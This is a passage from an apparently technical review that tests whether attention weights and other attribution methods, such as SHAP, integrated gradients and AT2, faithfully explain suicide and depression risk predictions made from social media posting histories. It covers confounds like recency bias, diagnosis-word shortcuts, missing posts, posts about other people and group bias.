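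Lee and colleagues' results suggest that removing the BiLSTM would be an easy improvement. Without it, F1 fell only from 82.30 to 81.69, and recall rose slightly. They do not report the variation between test runs, so even this small loss may not be real. Each weight would then apply to a single post, which seems to justify losing 0.6 points of F1 if the weights are to serve as explanations. Another option is to follow *RETAIN* (2016), a model of hospital visits that uses a recurrent network only to set the weights and leaves the visit vectors unmixed.

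### Newer systems and built-in recency

More recent systems still use time-aware attention, and some explicitly favor recent posts. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* uses nearly the same attention formula as Lee and colleagues, including the BiLSTM and the tanh. Its model predicts the risk level of a user's next post and worked best with only four earlier posts. On the paper's own dataset of 237 users, the model had an F-score of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for Lee and colleagues' model.

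This system adds two "influence" scores, one for protective factors such as coping strategies and one for risk factors. If $A$ measures how closely the user's averaged vector resembles the protective-factor vectors of the posts, and $B$ does the same for risk factors, the scores are

$$S_p = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad S_r = \frac{B}{A+B}$$

In a case study of one user, $S_p$ was 0.58 and $S_r$ was 0.42, which the paper presents as evidence that protective influences drove the fall in risk. This reading is doubtful because the scores sum to 1 by definition, so even a user who never mentions a protective factor gets a protective share above zero. The scores help shape the user's vector during training, but the final layer does not use them, so replacing 0.58 with any other number in the trained model would not change the prediction.

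*DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025) fixes the preference for recent posts in advance. Its system multiplies a content weight by a time weight that rises in equal steps from 0.1 for the earliest post to 1.0 for the latest, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If five posts had equal content weights, their final weights would be about 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. The last post would look ten times as important as the first purely because of its position.

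The content weights are not learned either. Miyaguchi and colleagues chose five of the 768 numbers in each post's vector as "depression indicators" and set their importance by hand. Single entries in such vectors rarely have a clear meaning, and the paper gives no evidence that these five are related to depression. The attention weights reflect the developers' assumptions instead of anything the model learned about users. The system had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, about what it would get by flagging everyone.

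Labels can also favor recent posts. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025), a dataset of 14,613 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, labels each user with the risk level of their latest post. If that post is among a model's five input posts, the model can do well by classifying it alone. High weights on the latest post would then be faithful, but they would reflect how the label is defined rather than how risk develops.

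A preference for recent posts has some basis, since Ballard and colleagues found that several symptoms worsen in the months before an attempt. But recent posts may not contain most of the useful information. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) followed 6,337 ordinary Reddit users, 12.1 percent of whom eventually posted in a mental health forum. They scored models by how often they ranked pairs of users correctly, where 0.5 is chance. A model of word use scored 0.763 with all earlier posts, at most 0.769 when recent posts counted more, and 0.677 with only the ten latest posts.

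Ten posts contain much less text than a full history, so part of that drop is unrelated to the posts' age. A comparison with ten random posts would separate the effect of age from the effect of having less text. Favoring recent posts did help the model identify users who would seek help, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.244 to as much as 0.326. Posting in a mental health forum is also a different outcome from suicidality. Still, developers have reason to test a preference for recent posts before building it into a model.

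A display could also separate the effect of a post's age from that of its content. *PaReGTA* (2026), a model of patient records, computes one average of a patient's visits with fixed weights that favor recent visits and another with learned attention. Showing both sets of weights for a user's posts could help a clinician see when a post ranked high only because it was new. The separation is incomplete because the learned attention can also respond to timing.

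### Testing the symptom

To find out whether a symptom changed a prediction, a researcher has to rewrite the words that describe the symptom and keep the rest of the post, as in the earlier example of lost sleep and a late match. An invented post labeled "irritability" might read, "Third night of bad sleep, and I snapped at my sister again."

The researcher could write three versions of the post: one in which the user slept well but still snapped at the sister, one in which the user slept badly but stayed patient, and one in which the user slept well and stayed patient. The date and the other posts should stay the same. Each version has to go through the whole model, because editing one post also changes the neighboring posts' vectors. As a control, the researcher should make an edit of similar length that leaves both symptoms in place, such as changing "sister" to "brother". If the control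 edit changes the prediction as much as removing the irritability does, the label "irritability" does not explain the prediction.

Lee and colleagues' symptom classifier can help check that an edit removed one symptom and kept the other, but a human reader should confirm this because the classifier makes errors. When a user mentions the same symptom in several posts, the researcher should rewrite all of them together, for the same reason that removal tests need to group similar posts.

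*Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), which works with clinical notes, treats each symptom as a concept that is present or absent and removes that concept from the model's internal representation without rewriting the text. This avoids editing thousands of posts, but it requires checking that the procedure removed the whole symptom and nothing else, which is harder to see in a vector than in a sentence.

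Studies of language models' written explanations show why such tests are necessary. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed clinical details in medical exam questions and compared each detail's effect on the answer with the importance implied by the model's explanations. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on an older Claude model's answers (0.32, against 0.10 for the next detail), but the explanations never mentioned it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), 19.2 percent of 156 symptom concepts drove the answer, the lowest share of the categories reported. Both results concern written explanations, so the figures do not apply to attention weights.

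### Testing the date

In Lee and colleagues' equations, time affects the prediction in two ways. The attention layer uses the number of days since each post, and the BiLSTM uses only the order. A researcher can therefore test them separately:

1. Change the dates but keep the posts in the same order. Any change in the prediction comes from the time gate.
2. Exchange the texts of two posts but keep the same set of dates. This tests the effect of putting the same content at different points in the history.
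3. Give every post the same $\Delta_t$. If the predictions hardly change across many users, the model barely uses the dates at all.

The latest post needs special care because the model measures every $\Delta_t$ from it, so shifting its date by a week changes the age of all the other posts.

A change of date can alter the prediction for reasons unrelated to the symptom. To test a full temporal attribution, a researcher should compare the symptom's effect at two dates. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to any level above the lowest. Then

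$$T = \big[p(\text{symptom, recent}) - p(\text{neutral, recent})\big] - \big[p(\text{symptom, old}) - p(\text{neutral, old})\big]$$

where "neutral" means the same post with the symptom rewritten. In an invented case, a post about hopelessness from three weeks ago gives a $p$ of 0.72, and its neutral version gives 0.60. If the researcher dates the post to five months ago, the values are 0.66 and 0.59. Hopelessness then adds 0.12 when it is recent and 0.07 when it is old, so $T$ is 0.05. A clinician could fairly conclude that recent hopelessness raised this prediction more than the same words would have done months earlier. If $T$ were close to 0, "hopelessness raised the score" might still be true, but the date would add nothing to the explanation.

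Some models would fail even a simple version of this test. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) inserted a post about being ill at either the start or the end of Reddit users' histories and checked whether models could tell the difference. None of the models, including one with a hierarchical attention network, captured the order. A display of that network's weights could still have shown a date beside every highlighted post.

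### Shuffling the order

Shuffling whole histories tests whether order matters across many users. *MambaTG* (2026), which predicts future links in networks, explains the difference between two versions of this test. In the first, the researcher trains the model normally and shuffles only the test histories. A drop in performance then shows that this model is sensitive to order, though the drop may partly reflect unfamiliar input. In the second, the researcher shuffles the histories in both training and testing, and a drop shows that the order contained useful information. A clinician is asking about the model that produced the score, so the first version is closer to what they need, and the second helps interpret its result.

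*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether Reddit users will later post in a forum about suicide. When the input was users' own posts, shuffling their order lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.74, and the paper concludes that preserving the order is critical. But the model reads at most 512 tokens, so shuffling may also have changed which posts it read. Shuffling only the posts that fit within the limit would remove this problem.

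The order of posts may matter for some predictions and not for others. Ahmed and colleagues' LSTM, which read posts in sequence, was better than a model that averaged the same post vectors at ranking users by whether they would seek help (0.790 compared with 0.758). But it was worse than a simple model of word use at predicting how soon people would seek help (0.667 compared with 0.698). Neither comparison isolates the effect of order, since an LSTM differs from the simpler models in other ways too. Still, the second result suggests that a sequence model won't necessarily be good at predicting timing.

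A shuffle test can also show where a built-in preference for recent events hurts a model's predictions. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a model of older patients' records in which the influence of events decays with time. Across 50 shuffles of about 63,000 patients' records, most performance measures got worse, so the model used the order of events, but recall improved. The paper suggests that the model gives too little weight to important conditions that a doctor recorded only once, years earlier. A risk model with the same kind of decay could miss a user who described a serious crisis once and then wrote about everyday things for months.

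## How weights mislead even when they pass the tests

Removal tests and edited posts show how a model used the posts it received. Suppose a model passes these tests, and its display shows signed contributions, groups repeated posts and corrects for any built-in preference for recent posts. A clinician could still draw the wrong conclusion because the data is flawed or because they misunderstand the display.

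### The same weight in short and long histories

Because each user's weights sum to 1, a weight of 0.10 is half the average for a user with 5 posts but 50 times the average for a user with 500. A clinician who saw 0.10 beside a post about hopelessness in each of two patients' histories could easily think the two posts mattered equally.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax makes this dilution unavoidable. If the largest and smallest logits differ by at most $\delta$, each of the $n$ weights satisfies

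$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le w_i \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

With a fixed $\delta$, every weight, even that of a decisive post, must shrink towards 0 as the history grows. In one experiment, a small model learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention concentrated on the right item in these sets but spread out as the sets grew. A risk model trained on short histories could similarly weight a user's thousands of posts almost equally, even if only a few were relevant.

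Dividing each weight by the even share helps, but it doesn't make short and long histories fully comparable. Suppose one post has a logit 2 higher than all the others, which are equal:

| Posts in the history | Weight of the post | Weight divided by the even share | Weight divided by the average of the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

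The last column stays the same because it depends only on the difference in logits, so it is the best of the three for comparing attention between users. To compare effects, a display should show how much each user's risk score changes without the post.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the median number of earlier posts was 36 for users found through general forums and 5 for those found through mental health forums. At those medians, a model that weighted a user's posts equally, regardless of content, would give each post a weight of 0.03 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Posts about sleep, or any other topic, would therefore get about seven times as much weight in the second group.

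The weights also sum to 1 for a user whose posts contain nothing worrying, so some post always ranks first. A list of "top posts" looks much the same at a risk score of 0.05 as at 0.95.

### Diagnoses and support forums as shortcuts

Most labels come from what users wrote about themselves, so the posts may still contain the label. Suppose the invented post "Finally got a name for it today: depression" has a weight of 0.6, and removing it lowers the risk score from 0.90 to 0.40. The weight passes the removal test, and a psychiatrist would find the highlight sensible. But the user already knows about the diagnosis, and the model may do much worse with people who haven't been diagnosed yet, who are the people early detection is supposed to find.

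Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, measured how much models depend on such words. Their models had to tell which of four Reddit forums a post came from: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicide. Some form of the word "anxiety" appeared in 69.3 percent of the posts from the anxiety forum. They deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and ran the models again. The F1 scores for anxiety were:

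| Model | Original posts | Condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| MentalBERT, trained on these data | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on these data | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, not trained on these data | 0.806 | 0.720 |

These losses probably overstate how much the models rely on the shortcut. "Anxious" describes a symptom as well as a diagnosis, so deleting it also removes real evidence. The three trained models also learned from unaltered posts, and might have relied more on other signs if the condition names had been deleted there too. Huynh and Pham suggest training on the stripped posts next. Their study also classified single posts. When Han and colleagues classified whole users, F1 fell by only 0.045, perhaps because a user's other posts supplied enough evidence.

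Deleting only the post that announces a diagnosis is not enough. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) removes one disclosure per user and acknowledges that others may remain in the timeline. The choice of control users can create another shortcut. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), the control posts come from forums on confidence, politics, sports and bicycle touring, and the dataset leaves out anyone who also posted in a mental health forum. A model trained on this dataset could treat a post about a cycling holiday as evidence of low risk only because some controls came from a bicycle touring forum.

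Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, checked what happens when models trained on such labels meet real patients. They trained four classifiers for schizophrenia, each with a different way of finding people with the condition, and tested them all on 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers. The areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, were:

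| How the researchers found people with schizophrenia | On the same kind of data | On patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| They followed a support organisation on Twitter | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| They reported a diagnosis on Twitter | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| They reported a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| They had a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The first classifier looked the best before it was tested on patients, but it tended to score them lower than the healthy volunteers. The phrases that raised its score most included "mental health" and "illness", which the patients rarely used. A display that faithfully showed what drove the score would have highlighted posts with those phrases, and those posts would have looked clinically relevant.

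With only 29 people, 0.38 could be chance, although 0.20 probably isn't. The patient data also seem to come from Facebook, so the change of platform may explain part of the drop. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found substantial losses when they moved depression classifiers between platforms. Even so, the results are a strong warning about labels that researchers still use, as *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) points out.

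A developer can check for this problem by searching the highest-weighted posts for names of conditions, treatments and support forums, then deleting those terms and running the model again. A stricter check uses only what users wrote before they first disclosed a condition or joined a support forum. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, used only posts from before each user's first post in a mental health forum.

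### Silence and missing posts

Suppose two users wrote the same five posts, but one wrote the last of them yesterday and the other six months ago. A model that receives no dates gives both the same score and weights. Some models that use dates would also treat them alike. Lee and colleagues, for example, measure each post's age from the user's latest post, so their calculation leaves out the time since that post.

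A change in posting may matter clinically. *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* describes research in which people posted more before a suicide attempt and less afterwards. But people also stop posting because they are busy, have recovered or have opened another account. In a separate analysis, Lee and colleagues ignored these possibilities and counted users as not having survived if they posted nothing for 180 days. They report that users with bipolar II disorder had the lowest survival rate and that this fits earlier clinical findings, but the result may only show that these users were more likely to leave the forums.

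How much a user posts can carry information too. According to *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, people who screened positive for depression posted more often, regardless of what they wrote. A weighted average discards this information. If every post in a history appeared twice, each copy would get half the original weight and the average would stay the same.

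It is unclear how much a risk model loses by ignoring the number of posts. Ahmed and colleagues' measures of activity ranked users better than the text did (0.797 compared with 0.763, where 0.5 is chance). But they were worse than text at identifying which users would seek help, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.162, against 0.244 for text and about 0.121 for chance. The ranking result may be partly an artefact, because dividing the number of posts by the posting rate gives the length of the user's observed history, which is close to the waiting time used to score the ranking.

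Other evidence never reaches the model. In *Navigating Suicide-Related Online Content in Individuals With Lived Experience of Suicidality*, 22.1 percent of participants had ever posted suicide-related content, while 59.7 percent had talked about their own experience offline. Users may also delete their most distressed posts, and Reddit limits how much of a history researchers can download. Developers then remove more when they clean the data. Han and colleagues dropped every tweet with fewer than four tokens, which would include one that said only "Not sleeping", because they considered such tweets less informative. They also stripped emojis from the remaining tweets.

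A display can at least mark long gaps on a timeline and show how many posts the developer filtered out or could not collect. A developer can test whether the model responds to silence by keeping the posts fixed and moving the prediction date forward six months. If the score stays the same, the clinician should know that a recent silence did not affect it.

### Posts about someone else

Suppose a user writes, "My brother hasn't slept properly since the move, and I'm worried about him." A model that responds to words about sleep and worry may give the post a high weight, and a display might label it "poor sleep", although the brother is the one who can't sleep.

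Similarly, for one of the two users in Han and colleagues' paper, four of the five highest-weighted tweets were news reports of violence against other people. Depressed users may share more tragic news, but a clinician who skimmed the list for the user's own symptoms would find almost none.

Sad and anxious words often come with mentions of other people. In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021), 27 percent of tweets with sadness words contained a third-person pronoun such as "she" or "them", compared with 16.7 percent of tweets without them. A pronoun doesn't prove that the sadness was someone else's, since "I miss her" also contains one. Support forums also mix posts about the writer's own distress with posts about someone else's. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* (Dutta, Gkotsis and colleagues, 2021) describes Reddit's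 SuicideWatch as a place for people at risk and for people who know someone at risk.

Researchers who label single posts usually separate the writer's own symptoms from other mentions of symptoms. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) excludes statements about other people, song lyrics without personal framing and retweeted news. The prompt in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) similarly instructs a language model to accept only symptoms that the writer reports as their own. Lee and colleagues excluded posts about the bipolar symptoms of relatives and friends. A model trained only on user labels gets no such instruction and has to learn the difference from which users have the label. It may predict well without learning the difference, because people who write about a depressed relative may often be distressed themselves.

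On average, third-person posts seem to hurt performance only slightly. When *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) put them back into the training data of its symptom classifiers, F1 fell by about 0.03. But the average is a poor guide to the effect on a user whose highest-weighted post is in the third person. Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin (2021), in *Deep Learning With Anaphora Resolution for the Detection of Tweeters With Depression*, built a model to separate what users write about themselves from what they write about others.

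A researcher can test whether the model distinguishes the user from the user's brother by changing "My brother hasn't slept" to "I haven't slept" and editing the rest of the post to match. If the model does distinguish them, the risk score should rise. If the score barely moves, the display should not describe the post as the user's symptom. The original post may still be worth asking about, since caring for an unwell relative can be a strain.

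### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Several of the news reports in Han and colleagues' example were about police violence. Some communities share such news more than others, for reasons that have nothing to do with depression. If the model treats sharing it as a sign of depression, people in those communities will get more false alarms, each with a highlighted post that seems to justify it.

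Studies of accuracy give good reason to expect such differences. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) found that depression classifiers trained on Twitter data performed systematically differently for underrepresented gender and racial groups. Differences in representation in the data did not fully explain the gap, so collecting more data from those groups may not be enough. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites a paper whose title gives a possible reason, "Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race".

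Dialect can also cause errors before posts reach a risk model. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett, 2017) examined 20,000 tweets and found that language tools worked less well on African-American English, even after controlling for message length. If a developer uses such a tool to filter or clean posts, some users' histories will reach the model with more gaps or mistakes than others. A model trained on few examples of slang such as "I'm dead", which usually means that something is funny, might also treat it as a reference to death.

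No published study seems to have tested whether attention weights are less faithful for some groups than for others. A researcher could simply repeat the removal test and report false alarms and missed cases separately for each group. Rewriting a post in another dialect without changing its meaning would show whether wording alone changes the post's weight or the risk score. Getting the data is harder, because most collections of posts don't record users' race or first language, and small groups give uncertain results.

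### Chosen examples

Many claims for attention rest on a few published examples. Han and colleagues show two users, and Lee and colleagues show two sequences from one of their 818 users. Neither group explains how it chose its examples.

In a large dataset, it is easy to find a user whose highest-weighted tweets look sensible. Han and colleagues' test sets had 842 users each, about half of them depressed. If the highest-weighted tweets looked sensible for only one depressed user in ten, there would be about 40 convincing cases. Readers who saw one of them in a figure could not tell whether the weights looked sensible for a tenth of the depressed users or for everyone.

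Random selection would make printed cases more informative, although two would still be too few. If a researcher picks $k$ users at random and finds no problem with any of them, the true share of users with a problem could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

This is 78 percent for 2 users, 10 percent for 30 and 3 percent for 100.

Comparing two depressed users also can't show what is distinctive about depression. Han and colleagues noticed that the same metaphor had a high weight for both users. Their system labels it "LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE" and often links it to the word "great". They describe the metaphor as common in depressed users' tweets but give no figure for users without depression, who presumably also use the word "great".

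The sample should include users whom the model misclassified, because clinicians most need the explanation for spotting mistakes. Ernala and colleagues examined such users for their own classifiers. One false positive was a healthy volunteer who had used words such as "mental" in casual posts, and one false negative was a patient who had written mostly about travel and hobbies. Readers can learn more about a model's weaknesses from these cases than from another correct prediction.

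Before anyone looks at the weights, a developer could randomly select equal numbers of correct alerts, false alarms, missed users and correct negatives. The paper could then print a few of these cases and report the removal test results for all of them.

### Reading a cause of the score as a cause of the risk

In the five-post example, removing post C, which is about hopelessness, lowers the risk score from 0.72 to 0.57. If the user deleted that post from their account, the score would fall by the same amount, but the user would be just as hopeless. The removal test therefore shows what caused the score but not what would make the user safer.

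Even researchers can easily mistake a high weight for evidence of a cause. Han and colleagues found the metaphor with a high weight in both users' tweets, and they suggest that it "may exacerbate depression" by increasing stress and anxiety. But their model learned which tweets and metaphors help to separate two groups of Twitter users. It would give a metaphor the same weight if depression led people to use it, or if something else caused both.

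The classifiers of Ernala and colleagues show that such patterns may have little to do with causes. The word "I'm" lowered the predicted probability of schizophrenia in the classifier trained on followers of a support organisation, but raised it in the one trained on diagnoses that clinicians had judged genuine. Faithful explanations of the two models would therefore show opposite effects for the same word. The direction of the effect depended on how the researchers had assembled the data. One likely reason for the difference is that the organisation's followers included professionals and charities, who may write less about themselves than patients do.

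Treating a problem that the weights highlight may not lower the person's risk, as Bentley and colleagues warned. For example, posts about poor sleep might raise a user's score only because people with severe depression in the training data often mentioned sleep. Even successful treatment may not lower the score, because the old posts stay in the history.

Checking whether an effect keeps its direction when the labels, platform or control group change can expose an accidental pattern. It can't establish a cause, because the same confounding factor may be present in every dataset. To establish a cause, a clinician needs research in which the suspected cause itself changed, such as a trial that treats insomnia and then measures suicidal thoughts. The wording of the display also matters. A developer can test the claim "This post raised the model's score by 0.15" on the model, but "Risk factor: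 hopelessness" may lead a clinician to assume something about the patient that the model's output doesn't establish.

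## Other ways to attribute a score to posts

A developer can assign a post a score such as "+0.15" in several ways. These methods differ in what the score means and how many times the model must run to compute it. Some work on any trained risk model, while others require a different kind of model.

### Contributions instead of weights

The change that takes the least computation is to display each post's contribution, its attention weight times its post score, instead of the weight alone. If the model encodes each post separately and has a linear final layer, this requires one multiplication per post and no extra model runs. In the five-post example, the post about hopelessness then ranks first with +0.75, and the post about the therapy session drops from first to last with −0.20.

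*CAR-MIL* compares attention weights with contributions in a single additive model, similar to the pathology model of Javed and colleagues. The inputs were sets of handwritten digits, and a set's class depended on whether it contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, so the researchers knew which digits supported or opposed each class. Contributions scored 76.8 out of 100 at telling supporting digits from opposing ones, while attention weights scored 53.4. Attention weights did slightly better at finding the supporting digits alone (82.1 against 76.4), but the scores varied so much between training runs that this difference may be noise. The main advantage of contributions is that their sign shows the direction of the effect.

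Contributions are less helpful in models with a contextual encoder or a non-linear final layer.

### Shapley values

Even in the simplest design, a post's contribution leaves out how the other posts' weights grow when that post is removed. Leave-one-out effects include this, but they don't add up to the total. The effects of the posts about hopelessness, the therapy session and irritability nearly cancel out, although the user's total is 0.95. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for the changing weights and also add up to the total.

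The idea is to add the posts to the history one at a time, record how much the output changes as each one joins, and average over every possible order. *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* gives the formula for a general model. For post $i$ out of $n$ posts, where $f(S)$ is the output for a subset $S$ of the posts, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

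Take posts C, D and E from the example and leave A and B in the history throughout. The contributions of A and B cancel, so the total starts at 0. Adding C raises it to 0.75/0.40, or 1.88, because C has 0.25 of the 0.40 in weight that the three posts share. Adding D then lowers the total to 0.69, and adding E brings it to 0.95. The six possible orders give these changes:

| Order of joining | C (hopelessness) | D (therapy session) | E (irritability) |
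|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E | +1.88 | −1.19 | +0.26 |
| C, E, D | +1.88 | −0.97 | +0.04 |
| D, C, E | +1.05 | −0.36 | +0.26 |
| D, E, C | +0.68 | −0.36 | +0.63 |
| E, C, D | +0.77 | −0.97 | +1.14 |
| E, D, C | +0.68 | −0.88 | +1.14 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.16 | −0.79 | +0.58 |

The three averages sum to 0.95. But removing post C would lower the total by 0.68, not by the score of +1.16 that a clinician would see beside it. The Shapley value also averages over histories the user never had, such as one with only A, B and C.

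Shapley values are most useful for repeated evidence. In the earlier example with four posts on hopelessness, removing any one of them lowers the total by only 0.2, but removing all four lowers it by 3.2. With the other six posts left in place, each of the four gets a Shapley value of 0.8, so none of them looks irrelevant.

But if a user wrote twenty such posts, equal sharing would give each a twentieth of the credit, and a list of top posts might include none of them. A developer can avoid this by treating all the posts about one symptom as a single unit. Grouping also makes the calculation feasible. Computing exact values for 362 separate posts would require evaluating about $10^{109}$ subsets, compared with 1,024 for ten symptom groups.

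For larger numbers of posts, the software package SHAP estimates the Shapley values by running the model on a sample of subsets and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. A related method, LIME, weights the subsets differently. With most models, the developer has to choose a stand-in for each missing input. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* points out that a model that accepts any number of items can run without the missing ones. Most models that average posts can do this too.

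*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* found that 70 percent of the depression studies it reviewed used SHAP as their main explanatory tool, and 15 percent used LIME. The review attributes SHAP's popularity to mathematical guarantees such as additivity. Those guarantees concern how SHAP divides credit, but they don't show that an average over hypothetical histories answers the clinician's question, or that a small sample of subsets gives a good estimate.

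Researchers also judge these methods by whether their explanations look reasonable, much as they do with attention. *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media* applied SHAP to a classifier of single posts and found that the word "die" and measures of sadness and negative sentiment ranked highest. The paper concludes that the model's decisions align with psychologically relevant indicators, but this result shows only that the explanation is plausible.

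### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid running the model on many subsets. As *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains, the method accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. For input $x$, baseline $x'$ and model output $f$, the attribution to entry $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

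The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. A developer gets a post's score by adding up the attributions for all the numbers in its vector.

The earlier example of a non-linear final layer shows why the whole path matters. The output was $\max(0,\ x+y-0.3)$, with $x = 0.2$ from a post about sleep and $y = 0.2$ from one about hopelessness. Suppose the attention weights stay fixed and both entries are 0 at the baseline. Both gradients are 0 for the first three quarters of the path, where $x + y$ is below 0.3, and 1 for the last quarter. Each post therefore gets $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, and the two scores add up to the output of 0.1. Multiplying each entry by its gradient at the end of the path would instead give 0.2 per post, a total of 0.4, which is four times the output. Shapley values also give each post 0.05 here, but the two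 methods can disagree in other cases.

Integrated gradients equal the contributions if the final layer is linear, the attention weights stay fixed, and the baseline is a vector of zeros. They add information only when the model is more complicated or the weights can change along the path from the baseline to the input.

The main weakness of integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the choice of baseline. A blank post still takes up attention weight that deleting the post would free for the others. A blank baseline therefore compares the user's history with one full of blank posts, rather than with one that has fewer posts. Using an average post as the baseline would give different scores, so the developer should report which baseline the display uses.

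### Learning to predict deletions from attention

In language models with hundreds of attention heads, the weights may contain useful information that a simple average across heads hides. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a method called AT2 that learns how far to rely on each head. For a piece of text $i$, such as a sentence or a post, the attribution is

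$$\tau_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the piece and $\theta_h$ is the head's learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they removed random halves of the input, recorded how the probability of the model's response changed, and adjusted $\theta$ until the summed attributions correlated with the recorded values.

Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. After training, attributing a new response took less than half the time of a single run. For users with 362 posts each, the training would take as much compute as calculating every leave-one-out effect for about 177 users.

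Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers to questions. It predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that need many removals for each new example. It also did consistently better than average attention, which did quite poorly for one of the models. This is good evidence that attention weights can support faithful attributions if removals are used to determine which heads to rely on.

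AT2 would add nothing to a risk model with one attention head. It would learn only one coefficient, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The therapy session would still come first in the five-post example. AT2 is a better fit for a large language model that reads the whole history. Even then, it is trained only for correlation, so its attributions can rank posts but don't give the size of each effect. Nobody seems to have tested AT2 on mental health text.

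### How the methods compare in tests

No published study seems to have compared attention weights, Shapley values, integrated gradients and deletions on the same model of users' posts. The survey *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2024) finds that researchers in the field often apply SHAP and LIME as well as attention, but using several methods does not test which is faithful. The closest comparisons involve images and clinical records.

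*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* compared methods on models that, like most risk models, learn from one label per set of items. In each dataset, labels showed which items were important. For the model with attention, the rankings agreed with those labels as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Ranking method | Photographs (about 30 segments each) | Sets of digits | Tissue images (264 patches on average) |
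|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Model run on each item alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Average of the last two methods | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MILLI (the paper's own sampling method) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Attention came last in every column of the table. In a deletion test on the photographs, it scored 0.005, hardly better than a random ranking, while the other methods scored about 0.3. That gap probably exaggerates attention's weakness, because the test covered both the correct class and the negative class, and attention gives the same ranking for both. Removing the key segments should make the correct class less likely and the negative class more likely, so the two results would largely cancel. A clinician who asks only about a flagged user would see a smaller difference.

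The tissue images are the most similar to long posting histories. Over a quarter of the patches were important, so removing one usually left plenty of similar evidence, and leave-one-out effects were barely better than attention. SHAP scored 0.72 when it sampled random subsets and 0.85 when the sampling favored very small and very large ones. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for posts should therefore describe how it chose the subsets.

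*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of six methods on patient records over time, across six combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients and Chefer's method, which combines attention with gradients, were the most faithful overall. SHAP and LIME were less faithful and took much longer. This again suggests that attention is more useful combined with gradients than alone, although the study did not include clinical text.

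These alternatives can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Liu and colleagues treat getting the direction right as a separate requirement from getting the importance right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' attributions. When a linear classifier used the features, SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the importance of the effects but −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. These figures are for internal features and may not carry over to posts, but a developer should check the sign of an attribution before displaying it as a reason for concern.

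### Models that predict only from selected posts

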